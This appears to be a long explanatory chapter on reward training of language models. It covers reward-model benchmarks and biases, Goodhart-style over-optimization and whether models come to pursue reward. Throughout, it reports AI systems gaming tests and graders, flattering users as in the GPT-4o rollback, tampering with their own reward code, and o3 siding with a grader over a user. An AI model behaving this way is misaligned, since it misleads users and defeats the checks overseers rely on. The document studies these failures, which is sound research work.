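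If a wrong answer scores 0, the same as abstaining, the expected score for answering is p, the probability of being correct, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. An ordinary pass-or-fail verifier rewards guessing in this way. Kalai and colleagues found the same scoring in most of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed. They argue that models begin inventing answers because of statistical errors in pretraining, and continue because developers tune them to do well on such tests. In an example from OpenAI's post about the paper, o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, slightly more than GPT-5-thinking-mini's 22 percent. But o4-mini answered 75 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent wrongly and abstained on the rest.

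In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) penalized errors during training, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They report 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reward training. A penalty can still fail if the model can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or if it never abstains during training.

### New abilities or better odds?

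A model can only earn rewards for answers it writes, so reward training may mostly make it more reliable at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Models trained with verifiers scored higher than their base models with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and then overtook them with dozens or hundreds of attempts.

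For example, a base model might solve each problem in 1 percent of its attempts. After training, it might solve half the problems in 90 percent of its attempts and never solve the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves (%) | Trained model solves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 16 | 15 | 50 |
| 256 | 92 | 50 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve half the problems. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that most of the trained models' solutions were ones the base model was already fairly likely to write. Training on solutions from a stronger model, however, let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. Copying therefore has an advantage when a model almost never succeeds on its own and a better model or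 a person can supply the answers.

One reply is that pass@k gives the base model too much credit. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers, a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if a judge model also approved the reasoning. On recent competition problems, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested. This result depends on how well the judge model spots faulty reasoning.

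Another reply is that most training runs are too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, the trained model became more reliable but did not solve more of them.

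Reward training may also build new abilities by combining old ones. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps to solve and the model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems makes each step 95 percent reliable, the model will solve the 30-step problem 21 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would have seen it solve the whole problem.

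*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) found something similar with invented operations on strings of letters. The model first learned each operation separately. Reward training on combinations of two operations then helped it with longer combinations, while SFT on the same kind of problem did not. Because the researchers had invented the operations, the model couldn't have learned the combinations in pretraining.

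In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data. They found that reward training extended what a model could do, even when the model was allowed 128 attempts, only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but within reach. On tasks the model had already mastered, reward training only made it succeed more consistently.

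Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. Morris and colleagues found that training 13 parameters can improve a model's mathematics, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. Verma also suggests this in a July 2026 book, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". But the runs in that book used one or a few GPUs, and the evidence for new abilities comes mainly from long training runs or from tasks designed to require new combinations of skills.

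## How reliable are the verdicts, and what happens when a model is trained hard against them?

Training a model by judging its answers can work better than training it to copy examples, but only if the judge is usually right. A test on ordinary answers shows how often the judge makes mistakes, but not what a policy will do after thousands of updates that all push toward a high score, so a reward model can do well on the test and still train a bad policy.

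### Testing a reward model

The standard test is *RewardBench* (2024), on which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing gives 50 percent, and NVIDIA's best model reached 94.1 percent, which leaves little room to tell good reward models apart. Some of the test had also leaked into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the popular preference dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference contained 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts until its developers removed them.

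*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In most of the benchmark, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of these prompts. A reward model that scored the correct answer above any given wrong one 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would succeed on 0.9³, or 73 percent.

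The prompts cover six areas, three of which are factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. "Focus" tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that stay on the question, and "precise instructions" covers demands such as "Answer without the letter u". "Ties" contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right color above every wrong one and gives the right colors similar scores.

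| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **79.5** | **76.7** | **76.5** |

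QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Claude Opus 4 had some of the best scores when the benchmark came out in June 2025. The Skywork model was released a month later, and its score of 84.1 was still one of the highest in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), published a year after the benchmark.

The ranking of judges also depends on the test. In the same comparison, RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge, beat Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3-8B by 83.9 to 82.6 on RM-Bench, but lost to it by 56.1 to 73.4 on JudgeBench, another test.

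### From benchmark score to trained policy

Developers want a benchmark to predict how good a policy will be after training with a given reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the first RewardBench no longer did this. Among the top reward models, higher scores were associated with worse results after training.

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark in two ways. First, they had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy, on seven sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87, which suggests that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

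They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor policies. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all gave policies about as good as DPO's, so a higher score within that range brought almost no benefit.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. A reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a Tulu policy badly, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their PPO experiments cover one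 small policy, so the exact range may not hold elsewhere. Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, which affects how fast a policy learns.

### What reward models overrate

Length is the best-documented bias. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies in three settings and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the policy still achieved most of the usual improvement over SFT. Either the answers were better mostly because they were longer, or the judges who compared the finished models shared the reward model's bias.

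RM-Bench measures the effect of style. It pairs correct and incorrect answers written with different amounts of detail and formatting. In the easy pairs, the correct answer has the more impressive style. In the hard pairs, the incorrect one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the share of pairs that various reward models rank correctly:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
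| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model does worse than a coin toss on the hard pairs, so style outweighs correctness in its scores. The bias is nearly gone in the last model, which suggests that it isn't inherent in reward models and that better data can remove most of it. Repairing an existing reward model is harder. A debiasing method tested in *Patterning in Practice* raised one model's score on hard pairs by 10.2 points, but only to 52.6.

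Reward models also favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a common misconception. The reward model scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45 percent of the time. People also preferred the false answer in some of the comparisons, so the reward model may have learned this from them.

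Other preferences come from the language model that developers use to build the reward model. The table offers a rough test. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* says that the Skywork-Reward-V2 models all learned from the same 26 million preference pairs. But the two 8-billion-parameter versions in the table differ by 16 points on the hard pairs, depending on whether they started from Qwen or Llama. Malik and colleagues found that the starting model mattered most in mathematics, where small reward models based on Qwen beat Llama-based ones with ten times as many parameters.

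Reward models can also inherit preferences about values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open reward models. Those built on Llama tended to favor words connected with agency, such as achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma favored words connected with community and affection. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, so a developer who inspects only that data would miss it.

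### Order, length and authorship in judge models

Judge models have some of the same biases and a few of their own. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed judges two answers to each of 80 questions, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65 percent of the questions. Claude-v1 did so for 24 percent, and for another 75 percent it picked whichever answer came first. They deliberately made the answers hard to tell apart, which makes order matter more than it normally would. Developers can ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match, but this doubles the number of judgments and turns many comparisons into ties.

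In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested how length affects the verdicts by comparing GPT-4's answers with its own standard answers, which should give a win rate of about 50 percent. The win rate fell to 22.9 percent when they told the model to be concise and rose to 64.3 percent when they told it to be verbose. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 percent.

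A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, because its own answers may be better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng addressed this by fine-tuning models to become better or worse at recognizing their own summaries. Models that recognized their summaries more reliably also favored them more. This is a concern for developers who want the judge and the policy to come from the same family, as Malik and colleagues recommend for reward models. All these figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current judges.

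### Why small errors grow

In an ordinary evaluation, a mistake that a judge makes once in 10,000 answers hardly matters. Yu and colleagues point out that training changes this, because any systematic mistake in the scoring becomes an incentive for the policy.

Suppose a reward model scores a policy's ordinary answers at 0. Once in 10,000 attempts, the policy writes an answer that is mostly praise for the question, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 10. If developers tested the reward model on 1,000 of the policy's answers, they would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the error. The table shows how often the flattering answer appears under best-of-N sampling and under the best possible policy for various KL penalties.

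| Method | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| One sample from the original policy | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 samples | 1.0% |
| Best of 10,000 samples | 63% |
| Training with β = 2 | 1.5% |
| Training with β = 1 | 69% |
| Training with β = 0.5 | over 99.9% |

Halving the penalty from 2 to 1 changes the flattering answer from a rare reply to the usual one. Developers who had seen good results with a penalty of 2 would have had little warning of this change.

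The policy also changes which answers the reward model has to score. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a reward model can learn from only a tiny fraction of them. At first it scores answers similar to its training examples. Pan and colleagues explain that the policy then starts producing answers unlike those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. They also note that a small change in wording produces a text the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why rephrasing an answer can change its score considerably.

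### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of answers at many points in training, which would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

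The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then leveled off and fell. This is over-optimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and set the original policy's score to zero. The gold score R is then

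best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. β here has nothing to do with the KL penalty. α describes how quickly the policy improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull the score back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The following example uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

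| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 64 | – | 0.67 |
| 12 | 144 | – | 0.04 |

The gain from best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples, so in practice best-of-N is fairly safe. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, since each update starts from the result of the last one.

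The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they then tested up to 60,000. They don't trust the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. It didn't exploit the proxy more, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both policies.

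### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a proxy can fail, and two of them explain most of the curve. The first is random error. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

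extra points of quality. If the error's variance is a quarter of the quality's, this comes to 0.8. The policy improves less than its score suggests, but it always improves, so random error of this kind can't explain why the gold score falls.

The second failure happens when the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy's answers grow well past the length readers want. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to failures like this. They had seen policies trained in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

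The experiment leaves out human raters' errors, because the gold model's scores count as correct by definition, whereas real raters sometimes pick an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, which may make them agree more than a reward model and a person would. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

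### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. When GPT-4 judged quality, DPO and similar methods followed the same curve as reinforcement learning, with quality rising and then falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. The formula for that curve fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic one. Smaller models, and models allowed to move less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

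Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of samples at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40 percent.

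They derived the rule from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement in quality can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developers could let the policy move further. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further does not improve quality and risks over-optimization. Under this limit, a tenfold increase in comparisons justifies at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

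With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well as Aouad and colleagues' rule, and slightly better when they added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they didn't use human labels, so their rule still needs testing in real training runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

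In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's main model, GPT-4o, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had judged the behavior unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update it discusses added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward,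 which had been limiting flattery.

The tests before release failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it measured whether users liked the answers. The new reward had trained the model to produce answers that users like, so sycophantic answers were likely to do well in such a trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

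In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over concerns about behavior even when the measurements look good.

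### Exploiting tests and rubrics

Flattery doesn't change a verifier's verdict, but policies can exploit verifiers in other ways. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a coding model that learned during training to end a program before all the tests had run, which the grader recorded as a success. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

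Finished models also cheat during evaluations. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a second set, mostly of software tasks. METR noted that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably made it easier to cheat.

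*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions fails, so every pass shows that the model prioritized the tests over the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. These results show that models exploit tests, but not how much of this behavior comes from reward training.

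Much cruder tricks can also fool judge models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a policy whose answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while it was being trained with a judge model. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked as correct. Other judges made the same mistake, in some cases when the whole answer was a single colon.

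Huang and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Their policy learned to raise its scores by opening with compliments about the user's question and commenting on how good its own answer was, neither of which made the answers better.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. In the flattery example, a strong penalty kept the bad answer rare. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not change its gold score at any given distance from the starting point, an effect they compare to stopping the training early. At the same distance, the proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between apparent and true quality was wider. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

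Developers therefore still have to decide where to stop, and the true quality they would need to know is expensive to measure. Distance is also a crude guide. A policy can use up much of its allowed distance on changes that don't affect quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior considerably.

Penalizing one known bias may also have side effects. In a study of over-optimization in DPO, a correction for length changed the balance between answer quality and distance from the starting model, but it didn't stop quality from falling and may have made the decline worse.

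### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates flattery and four others don't, developers can train on the lowest of the five scores so that flattery no longer raises the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested this idea in a setup like Gao's, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, practically eliminated over-optimization in best-of-N sampling. In PPO, these methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

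Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* Their ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still learned to produce answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. The reward models had all learned from the same preference data, so they shared some errors, which an ensemble can't detect. Using an ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

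### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also stop training before the policy has moved too far, ask raters to compare its new answers, and train a new reward model on data that includes those comparisons. The backflip experiments had already shown that judgments collected only at the start weren't enough.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for k rounds that together cover a distance d:

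R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the numerical example, a single run to d = 4 gives a gold score of 0.89, while four rounds of distance 1 give 0.50 each, or 2.00 in total. The estimate for four rounds assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together. The estimate must fail at some point, because otherwise developers could reach any score by adding more rounds.

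The extra term leaves α unchanged, so fresh comparisons don't reduce the random error that makes a policy improve more slowly than its score rises. They also don't correct raters' biases, so if people prefer flattering answers, the new reward model will learn to score those answers higher too. The method also takes rater time in every round.

### Capping and combining rewards

The flattering answer was dangerous because it scored so far above the others. Developers can reduce this danger by capping the reward, so that a policy gains nothing by going beyond a good score. Anthropic kept its AI labels between 40 and 60 percent for a similar reason.

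Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, apply a separate limit to each of several reward models. They look for the score at which each model stops being a useful guide. During training, they adjust the weight of each reward to keep the policy near that score. This improved the final quality in their experiments. But the limit for one reward depends on how it correlates with the others, and finding that limit requires an independent measure of quality.

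Combining different rewards can also prevent a high score on one quality from making up for a failure on another, as the essential criteria in Yu and colleagues' rubrics do. But testing each reward separately isn't enough, because in the GPT-4o update OpenAI added a signal that was informative on its own, and the combination trained a worse model.

### Revising rubrics during training

One advantage of a written rubric is that developers can change it once they see how a policy exploits it, though this only helps with exploits that somebody has noticed. Huang and colleagues studied the answers from an early training run, wrote a rubric that penalized compliments and self-praise, and used it in later runs. They report that training became more stable.

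Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automate the process. During training, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes new criteria for the differences that matter. The resulting policies did up to 8 percent better than those trained with fixed rubrics.

The rubric then depends on another model's ability to recognize a bad habit, and that model may itself reward flattery. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, each can reinforce the other's mistakes, and the criteria can drift from what the developers wanted. Scores from different stages of training also stop being comparable, because a higher score may only mean that the rubric has become easier to satisfy. To check whether the model has actually improved, developers need a fixed set of human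 judgments kept out of training.

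## Does a model trained on verdicts come to pursue good verdicts?

Reward training selects for high scores by design, and it raises a model's average score. That doesn't show that the finished model chooses its answers in order to score well, which is a separate claim that needs evidence. Calling a high score the model's "target" could mean either claim.

Three models could all answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, but for different reasons. The first has a habit of giving that answer to that question. The second tries to name the real capital. The third predicts what the grader's answer key contains and writes that. A verifier would give all three full marks, so their scores wouldn't distinguish them. If each model then learned, without further reward training, that the answer key wrongly lists "Sydney", the first two would still answer "Canberra", but the third would switch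 to "Sydney". Researchers disagree about how likely reward training is to produce the third kind of model.

### What reward does inside a network

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner starts from the update rule of a policy gradient, in which the reward only scales a step that raises or lowers the probability of an answer the model has already written. The model never needs to receive the score as input. Turner infers that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, so what a model ends up pursuing depends on which computations it was using when it did well.

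Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing the trash and how to grab it, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. But no update has strengthened a plan to get the button pressed, because the robot had no such plan when it earned its rewards. He adds that an intelligent robot that cared about clearing trash would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

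One objection is that training favors whatever scores highest, so it must eventually produce models that care about the score. Turner replies that the same reasoning would prove that people care above all about spreading their genes, since evolution selected their ancestors for that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a game gives a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

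Some theorems guarantee that a learner will learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner notes that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where no sensible learner tries every possible action. For example, a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner expected intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, but less than about other things. He was mainly discussing policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of their environment, and he wrote that he had not yet analyzed how pretraining a language model affects his conclusions.

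### Selection instead of incentives

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates the argument in terms of selection. He compares reward training to testing 100 dogs and breeding only from those that sit. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. Ringer prefers this to the common comparison with giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, after which the dog sits to get more biscuits.

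He applies this to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent got a reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards did not favor one over the other.

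Ringer also uses this view to separate two ways that training on human approval could lead to deception. If raters approve answers that mislead them, training makes such answers more common, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Alternatively, training may strengthen an internal goal that usually goes with approval, and the model may then deceive people to achieve it.

The breeding comparison also has flaws. Breeders choose among separate animals, while a policy gradient adjusts a single network step by step. A reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* also commented that training favors good solutions surrounded by other fairly good ones, rather than picking evenly from all the networks that would score well. We therefore can't tell much from selection alone about which of several equally rewarded goals a model acquires.

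Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since described training as strengthening patterns of thought according to the behavior they cause. Predicting the grader's verdict is one such pattern, so whether it becomes dominant depends on how well it performs compared with the others.

### Why predicting the grader might pay

Critics of Turner's essay replied that a model with a good understanding of the world would often get more reward by predicting the grader than by trying to do the task. Suppose a grader rewards the correct answer on 95 percent of tasks and a wrong answer on the rest. A model that always does the task properly gets an average reward of 0.95, while a model that always gives the answer the grader rewards gets 1. This advantage would disappear only if task completion and reward matched almost perfectly.

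The advantage has little effect unless the model already predicts the grader some of the time. If it uses this strategy with probability q and does the task properly otherwise, the average policy-gradient change to the strategy's logit is proportional to

q(1 − q) × (1 − 0.95)

This is 0.0125 when q is 0.5 and 0.00005 when q is 0.001, a difference of 250 times.

Turner made a related argument that a learner would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen and would develop other goals first. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models. Their pretraining text contains many descriptions of rewards and graders, so they can use these ideas from the start of reward training.

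Predicting the grader also works on many kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor a single goal that applies everywhere, because more situations reinforce it. For example, only coding tasks reinforce a routine for fixing code, while code, essays and mathematics can all reinforce working out what the grader will reward. Turner had considered this argument in 2022 and replied that varied training selects equally hard for models that simply do all the rewarded activities.

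### Networks that learn to look for reward

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners, which includes neither people nor current language models. He argues that the rule used to train a network doesn't determine what kind of procedure the network learns.

In his example, a simple network with no input chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Suppose REINFORCE trains the network to choose the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until many more updates have changed its weights.

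Suppose the same method trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the training includes many such switches. When the payout moves, this network tries the old lever perhaps five times without success and then changes to the other. Its weights are frozen, so the change comes from a procedure for finding reward that it learned in training.

The example shows that a policy gradient can produce a system that pursues reward, but not that this usually happens in language models. The network with a memory receives its rewards as input and can't choose well without them. A language model normally receives no score while it answers. Coding agents are closer to Gwern's case, because they can run tests and read the results before they finish.

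Other critics point to systems that plan ahead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches for the moves with the best predicted chance of winning, so it does search for reward. Best-of-N sampling also searches for a high score, although the language model inside it doesn't have to have that aim. Gwern thinks language models belong with these systems because they plan with an internal model of the world. Others think the distinction is too vague to settle the question except in simple cases.

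### Does reward hacking settle the matter?

Since 2022, language models have often cheated on tests, and people have asked Turner whether this refutes his argument. In a later essay he answers that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behavior. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to succeed, as when a coding model passes tests by writing the expected outputs into its program. The other is what he calls reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it.

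Turner says that almost all observed cases are specification gaming. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it access to its own reward code. The model changed the code in very few of roughly 33,000 trials.

He also warns against relying on what a model writes about its motives. When a model mentions getting a higher reward, the phrase may only mean doing well, or may repeat how people write about AI. The model may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

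Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it. A model would prove him wrong if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

A model could fall short of this standard and still be a problem. Developers couldn't trust a model that ignored its users' wishes whenever it expected the grader to reward something else, even if it never touched the reward code.

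In *Evidentialism about Reward*, which is mainly about people and animals, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals provide evidence of value without being what the mind values. He compares them to light on the retina, which provides evidence of how far away an object is.

On his account, a rational agent wouldn't stimulate its own reward signal, because that would only produce misleading evidence. It could also revise its values by reasoning, as when someone wants a donut less after reading that it has 600 calories. But if the signal is consistently wrong, for example because it responds to sugar when the true value is healthy eating, the agent won't learn the right values. The proposal doesn't establish whether any language model treats reward this way.

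### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some models do write about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. A user asks for an odd number, but a note attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to satisfy the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, picked this transcript because it was striking. To measure the tendency properly, they tested whether a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change, as in the example with the faulty answer key. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes.

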